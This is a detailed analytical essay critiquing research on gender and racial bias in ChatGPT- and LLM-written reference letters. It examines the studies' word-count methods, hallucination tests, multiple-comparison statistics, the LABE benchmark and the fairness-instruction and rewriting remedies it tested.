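Wan and colleagues also extracted every noun and adjective from the biography-based letters, calculated each word's odds ratio, and listed the ten most typical of each gender. Some of ChatGPT's words fit stereotypes: *warm*, *emotional*, *beauty* and *delight* for women, and *expert* and *integrity* for men. Others contradict them. The adjectives most typical of men include *respectful*, *humble*, *generous*, *charming* and *kind*, and the nouns most typical of women include *trailblazer*, *force* and *icon*. In Alpaca's letters,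 *illustrious*, *impeccable* and *remarkable* were typical of women, and *punctual* and *dependable* were typical of men.

Several words on the lists reflect only the change of gender, such as *actor* and *actress* or *father* and *mother*. Others look like noise, including *weekly* for women and *orange* for men. Ranking words by odds ratio makes such noise likely because it tends to put rare words at the top. A word that appears three times in the men's letters and once in the women's gets about the same ratio as one that appears 300 times and 100 times, although only the second is good evidence of a difference.

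The researchers summarised the lists with a word-association score called WEAT. A program represents each word as a long series of numbers, with similar numbers for words used in similar ways. WEAT uses these numbers to measure whether one group of words is closer than another to a chosen set, such as female names or words about family. Here, a positive score meant that the words from women's letters were closer to female names than to male ones, or closer to family words than to career words. All eight scores were positive, from 0.393 to 1.009.

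The scores add little because Wan and colleagues filtered the words before running the test. They kept only words that fitted one of the nine lists from the first experiment, which include "masculine", "feminine" and "personal", and dropped words such as *orange*. Words picked for their connection with a gender stereotype will often show that connection again when a program measures it. A fairer test would score all the typical words, or apply the same selection to words from letters shuffled at random between the genders and see how often the scores came out as high.

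The extracts in the paper have a similar problem. One compares two letters written from the same biography, in which the woman is "great to work with" and the man is "a standout in the industry". The researchers say they chose these passages by hand, so the passages illustrate agentic and communal language but cannot show how common the contrast is. Someone searching 6,028 letters could probably find pairs that lean the other way. ChatGPT also wrote only one letter for each version of a biography, so we can't tell how much two letters for the same woman would have differed.

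### Hallucinated content and the claim of amplification

The last part of the study concerns hallucinated content. Wan and colleagues suspected that the models might rely on stereotypes when they made up details, and concluded that the models were "propagating and even amplifying harmful gender biases" in this content.

To find hallucinated sentences, the researchers used an entailment model, which takes two texts and predicts whether the second must be true if the first is. The first text was the whole biography, and the second was one sentence from the letter. If the biography did not entail the sentence, the researchers counted the sentence as hallucinated.

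In Steppe's letter, this method should catch the recommender's statement that the two of them met as drama students in 1941, which ChatGPT made up. It should also catch the statement that Steppe is "a true asset to any production", an opinion typical of reference letters, because his biography does not entail it. The biography does support the sentence about his Golden Globe and Kennedy Center Honor. The hallucinated part of a letter therefore mixes false facts with ordinary praise. It may also contain true statements, since entailment models of this type can process only about 512 tokens at once, and Steppe's biography is several times longer.

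For each gender, the researchers then compared the hallucinated sentences with the full letters, again on formality, positivity and agency. They defined amplification as hallucinated sentences scoring significantly higher than the full letters for men, and significantly lower for women. Both tests were one-sided, so each could detect a change in only one direction.

A one-sided p-value near 0 is strong evidence of a change in the direction tested, while a value near 1 means the scores moved the other way. If there were no change, the p-value would usually fall somewhere in between. The published values are all close to 0 or 1.

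| Model and measure | p for women (hallucinated sentences score lower) | p for men (hallucinated sentences score higher) | Apparent direction for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, formality | 1.00 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁴ | Higher |
| ChatGPT, positivity | 1.00 | 8 × 10⁻⁹ | Higher |
| ChatGPT, agency | 3 × 10⁻¹² | 1.00 | Lower |
| Alpaca, formality | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸⁰ | 1.00 | Lower |
| Alpaca, positivity | 0.99 | 6 × 10⁻¹¹ | Higher |
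| Alpaca, agency | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.00 | Lower |

In every row, one p-value is tiny and the other is about 1. Wan and colleagues interpret each tiny value as amplification for that gender, for example that ChatGPT's hallucinations made women seem less agentic. But the same pattern would appear if the hallucinated sentences differed from the full letters in the same direction for both women and men. In that case, ChatGPT's hallucinated sentences were less agentic for men as well, but the test for men could not detect this because it was designed to detect only an increase.

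Suppose, for example, that the full letters are 57% agentic for men and 55% for women, while the hallucinated sentences are 47% agentic for men and 45% for women. Both scores fall by ten points, so the test for women would indicate amplification, while the test for men would give a p-value near 1. But the gap between men and women is two points in both the full letters and the hallucinated sentences, so the hallucinations have not amplified the bias.

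There is good reason to expect a shift that has little to do with gender. A biography can entail a sentence about a prize or a film role, but seldom a compliment or a polite closing line, so the hallucinated sentences will contain more compliments and polite closings for men and women alike. The effect sizes also suggest that the shift has little to do with gender. If about half of Alpaca's letters were for women, the conversion used above turns its formality result for women into a d of about 0.9, whereas the difference in formality between Alpaca's letters for men and those for women was only 0.09.

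The definitions also make a finding of bias very hard to avoid. If hallucinated sentences score higher than the full letters for both genders, the men's letters show amplification, and if they score lower for both, the women's letters do. If the scores are the same, Wan and colleagues call the result "propagation", meaning that the bias carries over unchanged. A model would show neither amplification nor propagation on a measure only if its hallucinated sentences scored lower for men and higher for women.

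None of this proves that there was no amplification. Both scores could fall, with the women's falling further, and the table would look the same. The way to settle it is to compare the two gaps directly:

D = (H_men − S_men) − (H_women − S_women)

Here H is the average score of the hallucinated sentences and S is the average score of the supported ones. Comparing against the supported sentences is cleaner than comparing against the full letter, which also contains the hallucinated ones. If D is reliably above zero, the gap between men and women is wider in the hallucinated content, so the models amplified the bias. If D is close to zero, they only repeated it. The released files Teddy lists include a table of ChatGPT letters with evaluated hallucinations, so a researcher could probably run this test without generating new letters.

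## Whether the differences persist across prompts and newer models

Wan and colleagues used a single prompt template in each experiment, and both models they tested are now obsolete. Other prompts or newer models might narrow the gap in agentic language or reverse it. Two studies by medical researchers offer the most direct evidence. Kaplan and colleagues tried six prompts on ChatGPT in 2023. Mao, Glenn and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation*, tried 30 on ChatGPT in October 2025. Both teams scored the letters with the same word-counting program, and some of their results depend on how it counts.

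### How the program scores a letter

The program Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC) contains more than a hundred word lists, called dictionaries, and researchers can add their own. For most lists, a letter's score is the percentage of its words on that list. A 300-word letter with six words from an agentic list scores 2% for agentic language.

LIWC ignores context, so it scores *leader* the same way in "She is not a natural leader" and "She is a natural leader". LIWC's *How It Works* acknowledges that a word such as *mad* can express a positive emotion, but argues that the surrounding words usually outweigh such errors. They do so better in long texts, and the page describes results from 10,000 words as far more reliable than results from 100. A reference letter has about 300 words, so a single word changes a score by about a third of a percentage point.

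The lists also overlap. In the version Mao and colleagues used, *accomplished* is on the lists for achievement, positive tone and "words to include" (taken from advice on avoiding bias in references). The achievement list also has *diligent* and *effort*, which other researchers would class as grindstone language.

LIWC also calculates four summary scores on a scale from 1 to 99. One of them, clout, is central to the 2023 results. LIWC defines it as the relative social status, confidence or leadership that people display in their own writing or talking. The exact algorithm is proprietary, but Kaplan and colleagues list its ingredients:

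clout = we-words + you-words + social words − I-words − swear words − negations − differentiation words

Differentiation words are words like *but* and *except*. The developers based the clout score on studies of people interacting, and earlier research had linked heavy use of *you* and *we* with higher status, according to UT Austin's *Trump's Simple Confident Language Has Strong Historical Roots* (2019). But reference letters are a different kind of text. The recommender is the one displaying status, so a high clout score on Mary's letter does not mean the letter presents Mary as a leader. A letter also has many social words simply because it is about a person.

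Those social words appear to include *he* and *she*. In Mao and colleagues' letters for a man called Eric, 6.0% of the words were on LIWC's "male" list, which includes *his*, and 10.4% were on its list of social referents, words that refer to people. Terms for relatives, friends and colleagues could hardly make up a tenth of a surgeon's reference, so the social list must contain most of the male list. The personal-pronoun list also contains *she* and *him*.

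This does not create a gender gap by itself, since letters for men need pronouns too. But if a model writes "she" where it would have repeated a man's name, the woman's letter will score higher for personal pronouns, social referents and clout, even if it makes the same claims about her. In Mao and colleagues' study, letters for a woman called Hannah had more social referents than Eric's (10.6% against 10.4%). Subtracting the gendered words leaves 4.3% for Hannah and 4.4% for Eric, so pronouns and other gendered words account for the whole difference.

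### Six prompts and 200 names in 2023

Kaplan and colleagues collected 1,400 letters from ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, almost all between 27 May and 14 June 2023. They preregistered their three studies, publicly recording their plans in advance, which made it harder to choose a convenient analysis afterwards. Research assistants typed each prompt by hand in a fresh private browsing session because the team suspected automated requests might give different results from ordinary use.

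The first two studies used the 100 most popular men's names and the 100 most popular women's names in the United States over the past century. Each name got one letter for each of six prompts. Three were short requests for a letter for a research position, an early career award or a "kind colleague award". The other three were longer versions of these, each with 17 words. None of the six prompts included anything about the candidate except the name.

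The researchers compared the letters on 28 word categories, 22 from LIWC and six they built from research and advice on gendered wording in references. They predicted no differences for the research position. For the two awards, they expected more communal and social language for women's names and more agentic and achievement language for men's. The table shows how letters for women compared with letters for men, counting only statistically significant differences.

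| Purpose of the letter | Agentic | Communal | Social referents | Clout | Differences in the predicted direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research position | Same | Same | More | More | No prediction |
| Research position in Colorado | Same | Same | More | More | No prediction |
| Early career award | Less | Same | More | More | 10 of 10 |
| Biological scientist career achievement and innovation award | More | More | More | More | 11 of 17 |
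| Kind colleague award | Less | More | More | More | 13 of 15 |
| Hardworking and compassionate colleague award | More | More | Less | Same | 10 of 24 |

ChatGPT clearly wrote differently for the two sets of names. Even the research-position prompts, which the team expected to be neutral, produced significant differences in about half of the categories. The evidence that the differences follow stereotypes is much weaker. For the long "compassionate colleague" prompt, 24 of 28 categories differed, but only 10 of those differences went the way the team had predicted, fewer than the 12 or so expected by chance.

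Wan and colleagues found their strongest result in agentic language, but this difference was the least stable across prompts. Letters for women's names contained less agentic language than letters for men's names on both short award prompts, and more on both long ones. The reversal may not be due to length alone, because the long prompts also replaced the "early career award" with a career achievement award for a biologist, which implies a more senior candidate in a particular field. Kaplan and colleagues found no single explanation for the reversals. Length seemed to matter in some cases and content in others.

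Social referents and clout were more consistent, each higher for women's names on five of the six prompts. Personal pronouns were higher on four. Kaplan and colleagues describe the clout effect as consistently strong, which on their scale means a d above 0.6, and suggest that it reflects a paternalistic tone in writing about women. The effect could also come from how clout is calculated. Social words raise the score, and so do fewer negations, which letters for women's names had on at least three prompts. The results for social referents, pronouns and clout may therefore largely be one result, and some of it may come from how often the model wrote "she". The letters are public, so a researcher could test this by removing the gendered words and scoring them again.

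The paper's abstract also reports more "communal or doubt-raising language" for women's names on four of the six prompts, which can be misread as meaning that all four sets of letters expressed more doubt about women. For the short research-position prompt, the only one of the team's six new word lists that differed was "words to avoid", which includes *hardworking* and *helpful*, neither of which expresses doubt. LIWC's lists of negations and tentative words are closer to what doubt-raising usually means, and on five of the six prompts the women's letters used words from one or the other significantly less often.

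The paper prints one excerpt where the contrast looks familiar. Nicholas, nominated for the early career award, "possesses exceptional research abilities", while Abigail is praised for her humility and "willingness to help others". But Abigail is also called "an exceptional role model", which is close to the phrase Wan and colleagues use in their title as typical of Joseph.

Although 200 letters per prompt give a fairly good picture of how ChatGPT responded to each one, six prompts are a small sample of what people might type. The paper also does not describe any random assignment of names to the five research assistants, who each generated about 40 letters per prompt. If one assistant typed mostly men's names and another mostly women's, a difference between accounts or days could be mistaken for a gender difference.

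### A hundred letters each for Mary and James

A chatbot's letters vary even when the prompt stays the same. To measure this variation, Kaplan and colleagues' third study used the short early-career prompt for 100 letters for Mary and 100 for James, the most popular names of the century. The two sets differed significantly on 15 word categories, nine of them in the expected direction, and Mary's letters were shorter.

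Mary's letters had more communal language than James's, but also more agentic language. In the first study, the same prompt had produced less agentic language for women's names as a group than for men's. The obvious difference between the two studies is the choice of names, so a test with one man's name and one woman's can give the opposite result from a test with a hundred of each.

The researchers also split each set of letters into four groups of 25 and checked whether the letters varied by similar amounts in every group. The spread differed between groups on 13 measures for James, including length and clout, and on four for Mary. About one or two would be expected by chance. Repeating a study with 25 or 30 letters for each gender may therefore give somewhat different results each time.

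### ChatGPT-5.0 in October 2025

Mao and colleagues instead used many prompts and few names. They wrote 30 descriptions of the relationship between a mentor and an applicant for training in orthopaedic surgery. Each description had two versions that differed only in the applicant's name and pronouns, with Hannah as *she* and Eric as *he*. They gave the prompts to ChatGPT-5.0 on 7 October 2025, with its memory feature off and each chat deleted before the next. On 23 October they repeated the test with every applicant named Alex, changing only the pronouns.

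They compared the letters on 32 LIWC measures. They used two of these, the lists of male and female words, only to check that the method worked. The table gives the main results and every other measure that differed significantly in either round. All figures except clout are percentages of words.

| Measure | Eric | Hannah | p | Alex (*he*) | Alex (*she*) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic | 2.15 | 2.11 | 0.76 | 2.10 | 2.18 | 0.56 |
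| Communal | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Achievement | 5.35 | 5.32 | 0.89 | 4.94 | 4.85 | 0.65 |
| Clout (1–99) | 74.4 | 74.9 | 0.81 | 73.5 | 73.3 | 0.91 |
| Personal pronouns | 9.82 | 10.48 | 0.005 | 9.84 | 9.86 | 0.92 |
| Auxiliary verbs | 4.17 | 4.67 | 0.045 | 4.35 | 4.32 | 0.90 |
| Communication | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.047 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Prosocial | 2.83 | 2.81 | 0.92 | 2.79 | 3.27 | 0.003 |

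Letters for men and women barely differed in their use of agentic and communal words, the categories at the centre of the earlier research. Given the length of the letters, Eric and Hannah each received about six and a half agentic words and a little under three communal ones. Letters for men and women were also about the same length.

Mao and colleagues nonetheless conclude that ChatGPT's letters show "nuanced and systematic" differences by gender. They suggest that the extra auxiliary verbs, such as *can* and *could*, may reflect hedging, and that the extra communication words may present women in terms of relationships. But the auxiliary-verb list also includes *is*, *has* and *did*, and LIWC's tentative words, which measure hedging more directly, were slightly more common in Eric's letters. The pronoun gap is two or three words per letter, and about half of it comes from gendered words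 such as *she* and *her*.

### Thirty comparisons at once

There is a more basic reason to doubt these four differences. Leaving out the two checks, Mao and colleagues made 30 comparisons in each round and called a result significant if p was below 0.05. If ChatGPT had treated men and women identically, the expected number of false positives per round would be

30 × 0.05 = 1.5

and, if the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one would be

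1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.79

The first round produced three significant results. If there were no real differences, three or more would still appear about one time in five. Over both rounds, the study found four significant results in 60 comparisons, and chance alone would produce three on average.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With 30 comparisons, the threshold drops from 0.05 to about 0.0017. The smallest p-values were 0.005 in the first round and 0.003 in the second, so no result passes.

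The Bonferroni correction is strict because it aims to keep the chance of even one false positive below 5%. Kaplan and colleagues used a milder method, the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th with a limit of k × 0.05/m, where m is the number of comparisons. The last p-value that is at or below its limit counts as significant, along with all those before it. For Hannah and Eric, the three smallest p-values are 0.005, 0.045 and 0.047, and their limits are about 0.0017, 0.0033 and 0.005. None of these results is significant under this method, and neither is the result for Alex. By contrast, most of Kaplan and colleagues' results remained significant after the correction.

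The two rounds also had no differences in common. With Alex, the only difference was more prosocial words (such as *dependable* and *loyal*) for women, which was not among the three differences between Hannah and Eric. Mao and colleagues suggest that a gendered name and a pronoun together give the model a stronger signal than a pronoun alone. That could explain why fewer categories differed with Alex, but not why prosocial language differed only when the signal was weaker, whereas chance could explain both.

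### What 30 pairs could miss

A study that finds no difference may have been too small to detect one. Mao and colleagues calculated that their study had an 80% chance of detecting a medium effect, d = 0.53, or larger. The 2023 gap in agentic language was only about 0.27 by the original scoring. A study of 30 pairs would have about a 30% chance of detecting an effect that size, and it would take about 110 pairs to have an 80% chance.

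A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data. For agentic language, the interval calculated from the published averages and p-value runs from about one extra word per letter for Eric to slightly less than one extra word for Hannah. In standard deviations, that is roughly 0.5 in the man's favour to 0.4 in the woman's. A gap like the one in 2023 is well within this range, and so is a gap in the opposite direction.

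Mao and colleagues argue that differences too small for their study to detect are less likely to affect how readers judge an applicant. This argument is reasonable for a single letter but not for thousands of letters.

The study is more informative about clout. Thirty pairs would probably have been enough to detect an effect as large as Kaplan and colleagues', but the scores for Hannah and Eric differed by half a point on a 99-point scale. The same calculation gives an upper limit of about d = 0.4 in Hannah's favour, so an effect as strong as the one in 2023 is unlikely for these prompts.

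It is unclear whether the newer model caused the improvement, because the prompts also differed. Kaplan and colleagues supplied only a name, while Mao and colleagues described the applicant's work with the recommender, which left the model fewer details to invent. Running the same prompts on both versions of ChatGPT would separate the effect of the model from that of the prompt, but nobody appears to have done this.

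The amount of bias may also depend on the field. Mao and colleagues cite a systematic review that found no significant bias against women in human-written references for orthopaedic residencies. *Evaluation of Gender Bias in Psychiatry Residency Letters of Recommendation* (2026) found much the same in human-written letters at one programme, where the only word categories that differed were references to women and to men. If letters in a field treat men and women alike, a model that imitates them well would too, though its letters for other jobs could still differ by gender.

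### Other letter studies

An earlier ChatGPT study, *Gender Bias in Artificial Intelligence-Written Letters of Reference* (2024), also found no significant gender gap. Its prompts described otherwise identical men and women who wanted to train as ear, nose and throat surgeons. A calculator that counts words associated with men or women put the share of male-associated words at 39.15% in women's letters and 37.85% in men's (p = 0.77). All the letters leaned towards male-associated words. Unlike changing gender, changing the applicant's school, research or other activities significantly altered the balance.

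*Bias Perpetuates Bias* reported the opposite for surgeons seeking promotion. Its three letters for a "female" surgeon mentioned compassion and empathy more often, while its three for a "male" surgeon mentioned reputation and skill more often. Six letters are far too few to distinguish a pattern from ordinary variation, as the batches for Mary and James show.

For *Gender and Racial Bias in AI-Generated Letters of Recommendation*, presented at the American Educational Research Association's annual meeting in April 2026, researchers had ChatGPT write letters about fictional students. They varied the students' names and whether the students had qualities usually seen as masculine, such as being analytical, or feminine, such as being kind. Besides counting words and coding themes, they asked faculty members to guess each student's race and gender. If readers can do this better than chance once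 the obvious cues are removed, the differences are large enough for people to notice, which a word count can't establish. The abstract reports that letters differed with details as small as a last name, but it gives no figures and doesn't identify the version of ChatGPT.

*Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (2026) trained language models to do the same guessing task, classifying human-written letters by the applicant's gender after removing names, pronouns and other explicit markers. The best model was right 68% of the time. Removing less obvious cues as well lowered accuracy by up to 5.5%, but it remained above chance. This method can find patterns that nobody listed in advance, though in real letters those patterns may reflect differences in what the applicants did rather than bias.

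### Evidence from newer models on other tasks

Research on résumés gives some idea of how newer models behave. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) had 13 models screen applications that differed in the candidate's gender. GPT-3.5-turbo was the only one that significantly favoured men, by 1.92 percentage points. Ten others significantly favoured women, by between 0.18 and 5.80 points, and two, including GPT-5.4-mini, showed no clear preference. These results suggest that GPT-3.5, the model used in both large letter studies of 2023, is a poor guide to how newer models behave. They do not prove that newer models write better letters for women, because choosing candidates is a different task from describing them.

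Differences persist in résumés that models write. Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) summarises an experiment, published that November in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, in which six models wrote 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations. After the researchers removed direct references to gender, a classifier could still identify the assigned gender 81% of the time. When models then screened the résumés, the average gap between men and women was close to zero, but women were at a disadvantage in some male-dominated occupations and at an advantage in some female-dominated ones. The pattern depended on the model and on whether the prompt stated the gender or only implied it with a name. More detail about education and experience reduced some differences in the writing.

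LIWC would not detect some of these differences. Stanford University (2025) reported on a study in *Nature* in which ChatGPT's résumés for hypothetical women made them younger and less experienced than men. A letter crediting Hannah with four years of research and one crediting Eric with seven could have identical scores for agentic and communal language, so finding the gap requires checking the facts the model invented.

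*Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) shows that a prompt can also increase stereotyping. In career essays written with a deliberately biased prompt, 74% of the recommended occupations matched the stereotype for the subject's gender, compared with 35% under a neutral prompt. Under the neutral prompt, agency scores for women and men differed by only 0.019, because the model described both in the agentic terms usually associated with men. Someone comparing only men with women would find those essays nearly equal, although the way the model describes both is itself stereotyped.

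No published study of these letters appears to cover the models people use at the end of 2026. The newest model identified in any study is ChatGPT-5.0, and the evidence on it comes from 60 pairs of letters, all for orthopaedic surgery. Kaplan and colleagues published their word lists along with their letters, so repeating their six prompts on a current model would take little work.

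## Race and gender combined, and attempts to reduce bias

Nearly all the studies described so far sort candidates by gender alone. Mao and colleagues count this among the limitations of their own test. Leaving race out can hide a problem that affects only some women or only some men. Suppose a model writes 120 letters, and a researcher works out the average percentage of agentic sentences for each group:

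| | Women | Men | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black candidates | 40% (10 letters) | 60% (10 letters) | 50% |
| White candidates | 52% (50 letters) | 48% (50 letters) | 50% |
| Average | 50% | 50% | |

The letters for Black women are clearly the least agentic here, but separate tests for racial bias and gender bias would detect neither. Bias that affects a combination of groups in this way is called intersectional bias. *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025) notes that Crenshaw introduced the idea of intersectionality in 1989 to describe how overlapping identities can compound discrimination.

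In this example the gender gap depends on race, which statisticians call an interaction. Men's letters are 20 points ahead of women's among Black candidates and 4 points behind among White candidates. Black women can also be worst off without an interaction. If a model's letters are 5 points less agentic for women and also for Black candidates, Black women's letters will be 10 points less agentic than White men's. Separate tests for gender and race would detect each 5-point penalty but not the full 10-point gap.

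### The LABE benchmark

Wan and Chang tested such combinations with a benchmark called Language Agency Bias Evaluation (LABE). It has 5,400 prompts: 2,400 for biographies, 2,400 for reference letters and 600 for student reviews of professors. Each letter prompt gives only the candidate's name, age, race, gender and occupation. The letter prompts cover four racial groups, two genders, five names for each combination of race and gender, five ages and twelve occupations, with 300 prompts for each of the eight combined groups.

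Few recommenders would tell a chatbot that a candidate is "Black" or "White", so these prompts are less realistic than they look. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a test of 14.8 million prompts in which different cues for the same group, such as a name or a label, had only partly overlapping effects on models' answers. The LABE results may therefore not hold for letters in which only the name suggests race.

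Wan and Chang scored the text with the second agency classifier mentioned earlier. They built it from 3,724 sentences written by ChatGPT, after two people had checked the labels. The classifier was right on 91.69% of the 373 sentences held back for testing, compared with 46.65% for matching words against agentic and communal lists.

Its accuracy on real letters is probably lower, because the researchers removed ambiguous sentences from the set. A letter contains plenty of these, such as "I have known Keisha for three years", and the classifier has to label every one as agentic or communal. With only two labels, the two percentages always add up to 100. Wan and Chang subtract one from the other to get what they call the ratio gap:

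g = % agentic − % communal = 2 × (% agentic) − 100

A set of letters with 55% agentic sentences has a ratio gap of 10, and one with 60% has a ratio gap of 20. Any difference in the ratio gap is therefore twice the difference in the percentage of agentic sentences.

The bias score is the variance of g across groups. Wan and Chang do not write out the formula, but their published averages fit the usual one for a sample:

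V = [(g₁ − ḡ)² + … + (g_k − ḡ)²] / (k − 1)

Here k is the number of groups and ḡ is the average of their ratio gaps. In ChatGPT's letters, the ratio gap was 15.85 for men and 6.52 for women. Each is 4.665 from the average, so V = (4.665² + 4.665²)/(2 − 1), or about 43.5, which is close to the published score of 43.56. Dividing by k instead of k − 1 would give about 21.8. An appendix labels the race scores as standard deviations, but the same calculation shows that they are variances too.

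A score of 43.56 reflects a small gap. In men's letters, 57.9% of sentences were agentic, compared with 53.3% in women's, a difference of about 0.6 of a sentence in a 13-sentence letter. Because the gap is squared, doubling it quadruples the score, and the score is the same whichever group is ahead.

### Race, gender and both together

The table gives the LABE scores for reference letters, where zero means no difference between groups. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and the two open ones were small even by the standards of the time.

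| Model | Gender | Race | Race and gender combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 43.56 | 8.02 | 32.16 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.06 | 7.90 | 45.63 |
| Llama3-8B | 44.93 | 26.29 | 49.94 |

All three models wrote more agentic letters for men than for women in every racial group. Averaged over both genders, White candidates' letters were the most agentic and Black candidates' the least. In ChatGPT's letters, the share of agentic sentences was highest for White men (59.9%) and lowest for Black women (52.3%). Llama3's letters were also the most agentic for White men and the least for Black women, but Mistral's least agentic letters were for Hispanic women.

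Wan and Chang conclude that the models have "remarkably higher levels of intersectional bias" than of gender or racial bias. In the letters, this is true only of Llama3. The comparison is also misleading, because the combined score already contains the other two. For two genders and four racial groups of equal size, the formula for variance gives

V_combined = (4 × V_gender + 6 × V_race + I) / 7

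where I is the contribution of the interaction, which is zero if the gender gap is the same in every racial group. A model that scored 40 for gender and 40 for race would score about 57 for the combination without any interaction at all. A high combined score is therefore not evidence that a model treats Black women worse than its separate race and gender gaps would predict.

By this formula, the interaction between race and gender accounts for about 0.1% of the variation among the eight groups' published averages for ChatGPT, 3% for Llama3 and 11% for Mistral. ChatGPT's gender gap in g was between 8.8 and 9.7 points in all four racial groups. Black women got its least agentic letters because the gender gap and a separate racial gap added up. Mistral's letters do seem to show an interaction, but the gender gap was narrowest among Black candidates (4.4 points) and widest among Hispanic ones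 (16.1).

Later work on other tasks has found no single pattern either. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), six models rated job advertisements from the viewpoint of job seekers of different races and genders. When the wording was subtly exclusionary, ratings were lowest for Black job seekers, at 6.80 out of 10 for women and 6.78 for men, and the study found no interaction between race and gender. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026), one model, Gemma-9B, gave Black and Hispanic women higher expertise scores than other groups and gave White men much lower ones. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) found no consistent direction in models' résumé ratings across six race-gender groups.

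### Whether models are more biased than people

Wan and Chang also report that text written by language models shows more gender bias than text written by people. They compared the ratio gap for men with the ratio gap for women in each kind of writing.

| Text | "Human" set | ChatGPT | Mistral | Llama3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 10.12 | 8.49 | 10.87 | 8.51 |
| Professor reviews | 1.86 | 6.57 | 8.14 | 11.51 |
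| Reference letters | 4.64 | 9.33 | 10.84 | 9.44 |

Wan and Chang found no large public collection of real reference letters, so for their "human" letters they used biography-based ones that models had generated for the 2023 study. They disclose this and call the letters a proxy, but their chart labels them "Human". Their study therefore doesn't support the claim that models write more biased reference letters than people do.

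The evidence for the other two kinds of text is mixed. In biographies, two of the three models had a smaller gap than human writers did. In professor reviews, the models' gaps were larger than the human gap, but the human reviews are about real professors, who may have taught differently from one another, while the models wrote about invented professors with matching descriptions. The gap in human reviews also varied widely between departments. Men were 43.91 points ahead in accounting and 20.77 behind in fine arts, though the accounting figure comes from only 42 reviews of men and 20 of women.

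Including a biography in the prompt may narrow the gender gap in letters written by models. Of the two sets of letters compared, one came from prompts with a biography and the other from prompts with only a bare description. The gender gap with a biography was about half the size of ChatGPT's gap without one. The prompts also differed in other ways, including whether they stated the candidate's race, so the biography may not be the only reason.

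### Asking the model to be fair

An obvious remedy is a fairness instruction, a sentence in the prompt that tells the model to avoid bias. Wan and Chang added one to the end of 96 randomly chosen prompts for each kind of text. They also tried a method of their own, selective rewriting, on the same number. These are the scores for reference letters:

| Model | Method | Gender | Race | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
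| ChatGPT | None | 40.99 | 13.57 | 43.65 |
| ChatGPT | Fairness instruction | 3.15 | 51.36 | 62.79 |
| ChatGPT | Selective rewriting | 13.33 | 15.95 | 29.49 |
| Mistral | None | 38.76 | 14.96 | 47.23 |
| Mistral | Fairness instruction | 89.50 | 62.29 | 107.38 |
| Mistral | Selective rewriting | 31.16 | 7.82 | 29.64 |
| Llama3 | None | 21.60 | 49.92 | 61.52 |
| Llama3 | Fairness instruction | 27.58 | 23.95 | 49.33 |
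| Llama3 | Selective rewriting | 1.66 | 8.20 | 31.14 |

With the instruction, ChatGPT's gender gap nearly disappeared, but its race score almost quadrupled. Mistral got worse on every measure. Llama3 improved on race and on the combined race and gender measure but got slightly worse on gender.

Wan and Chang warn that such instructions can cause both amplification, where an existing gap widens, and overshooting, where the gap reverses. Amplification occurred with Mistral, whose gender score corresponds to a gap in g of about 9 points without the instruction and 13 with it. Overshooting occurred with ChatGPT. In the full benchmark, its letters were more agentic for Hispanic men than for Hispanic women (57.6% against 53.0%), but with the instruction they were more agentic for the women (56.1% against 52.1%). The score does not reflect the direction of a gap, so it cannot be used to tell an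 overshoot from a gap that never closed.

ChatGPT's higher race score with the instruction came almost entirely from Asian candidates. In their letters, 47.4% of sentences were agentic, compared with between 54.1% and 54.4% for White, Black and Hispanic candidates. The gap between Black and White candidates had almost disappeared, so a study comparing only those two groups would have concluded that the instruction worked.

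The sample is too small to support much of this. Its 96 prompts include only about 24 for each racial group and 12 for each combined group. Even without any remedy, scores changed greatly when only the choice of prompts differed. Mistral's gender score for professor reviews was 36.61 on all 600 prompts but 0.05 on the 96. Llama3's race score for letters was 26.29 on the full set and 49.92 on the sample.

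By a rough calculation, chance could also easily produce a change from 43.65 to 62.79. Suppose each letter has 13 sentences, each sentence has a 55% chance of being agentic, and the model treats everyone alike. The combined score from 96 letters would still average about 63, because chance alone makes the group averages differ. Wan and Chang averaged their results over three runs. If they pooled the letters before calculating the variance, this average would be about 21.

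Wan and Chang conclude that fairness instructions frequently make bias worse. However, the bias score, averaged over gender, race and the two combined, rose in four of the nine pairings of model and text type and fell in five, which is about what would happen if the instructions had no effect. A safer conclusion is that nobody should assume a fairness instruction works without testing it on the model and kind of letter in question.

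Newer research suggests that an instruction to reduce bias could give misleading results. In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025), prompts that signalled a test of gender bias made models prefer "they" and avoid "he". The text looks more neutral, but this does not show that the model describes men and women equally well. Using "they" would also be an error in a letter for a man who uses *he*.

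### Rewriting the communal sentences

In selective rewriting, the classifier marks the communal sentences in a finished draft, and the model rewrites them to be more agentic. This method gave the best overall score for letters in all three models. Across the nine pairings, it came first in five, the fairness instruction in two, and leaving the text unchanged in two.

These results overstate how well the method works, because the same classifier chose the sentences to rewrite and scored the result. A rewrite that suited the classifier would raise the agency score even if readers saw no improvement. Rewriting also helped some groups more than others. In Mistral's professor reviews, the share of agentic sentences rose from 47.9% to 64.7% for White men and from 38.0% to 51.3% for Black women, so the gap grew from about 10 percentage points to 13.

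A more serious problem for reference letters is that the rewrite can add unsupported claims, which the recommender would then be signing. In one published example, a review of an accounting professor called Carmen says that she "goes out of her way" to make sure everyone keeps up. The rewrite says she does this "by implementing effective teaching strategies", and changes her "unique perspective" to a "unique and strategic perspective". The model had no information about her strategies, but these additions raised the review's agency score from four sentences in nine to five. The method also treats every communal sentence as a defect, even in a letter for a job that calls for kindness.

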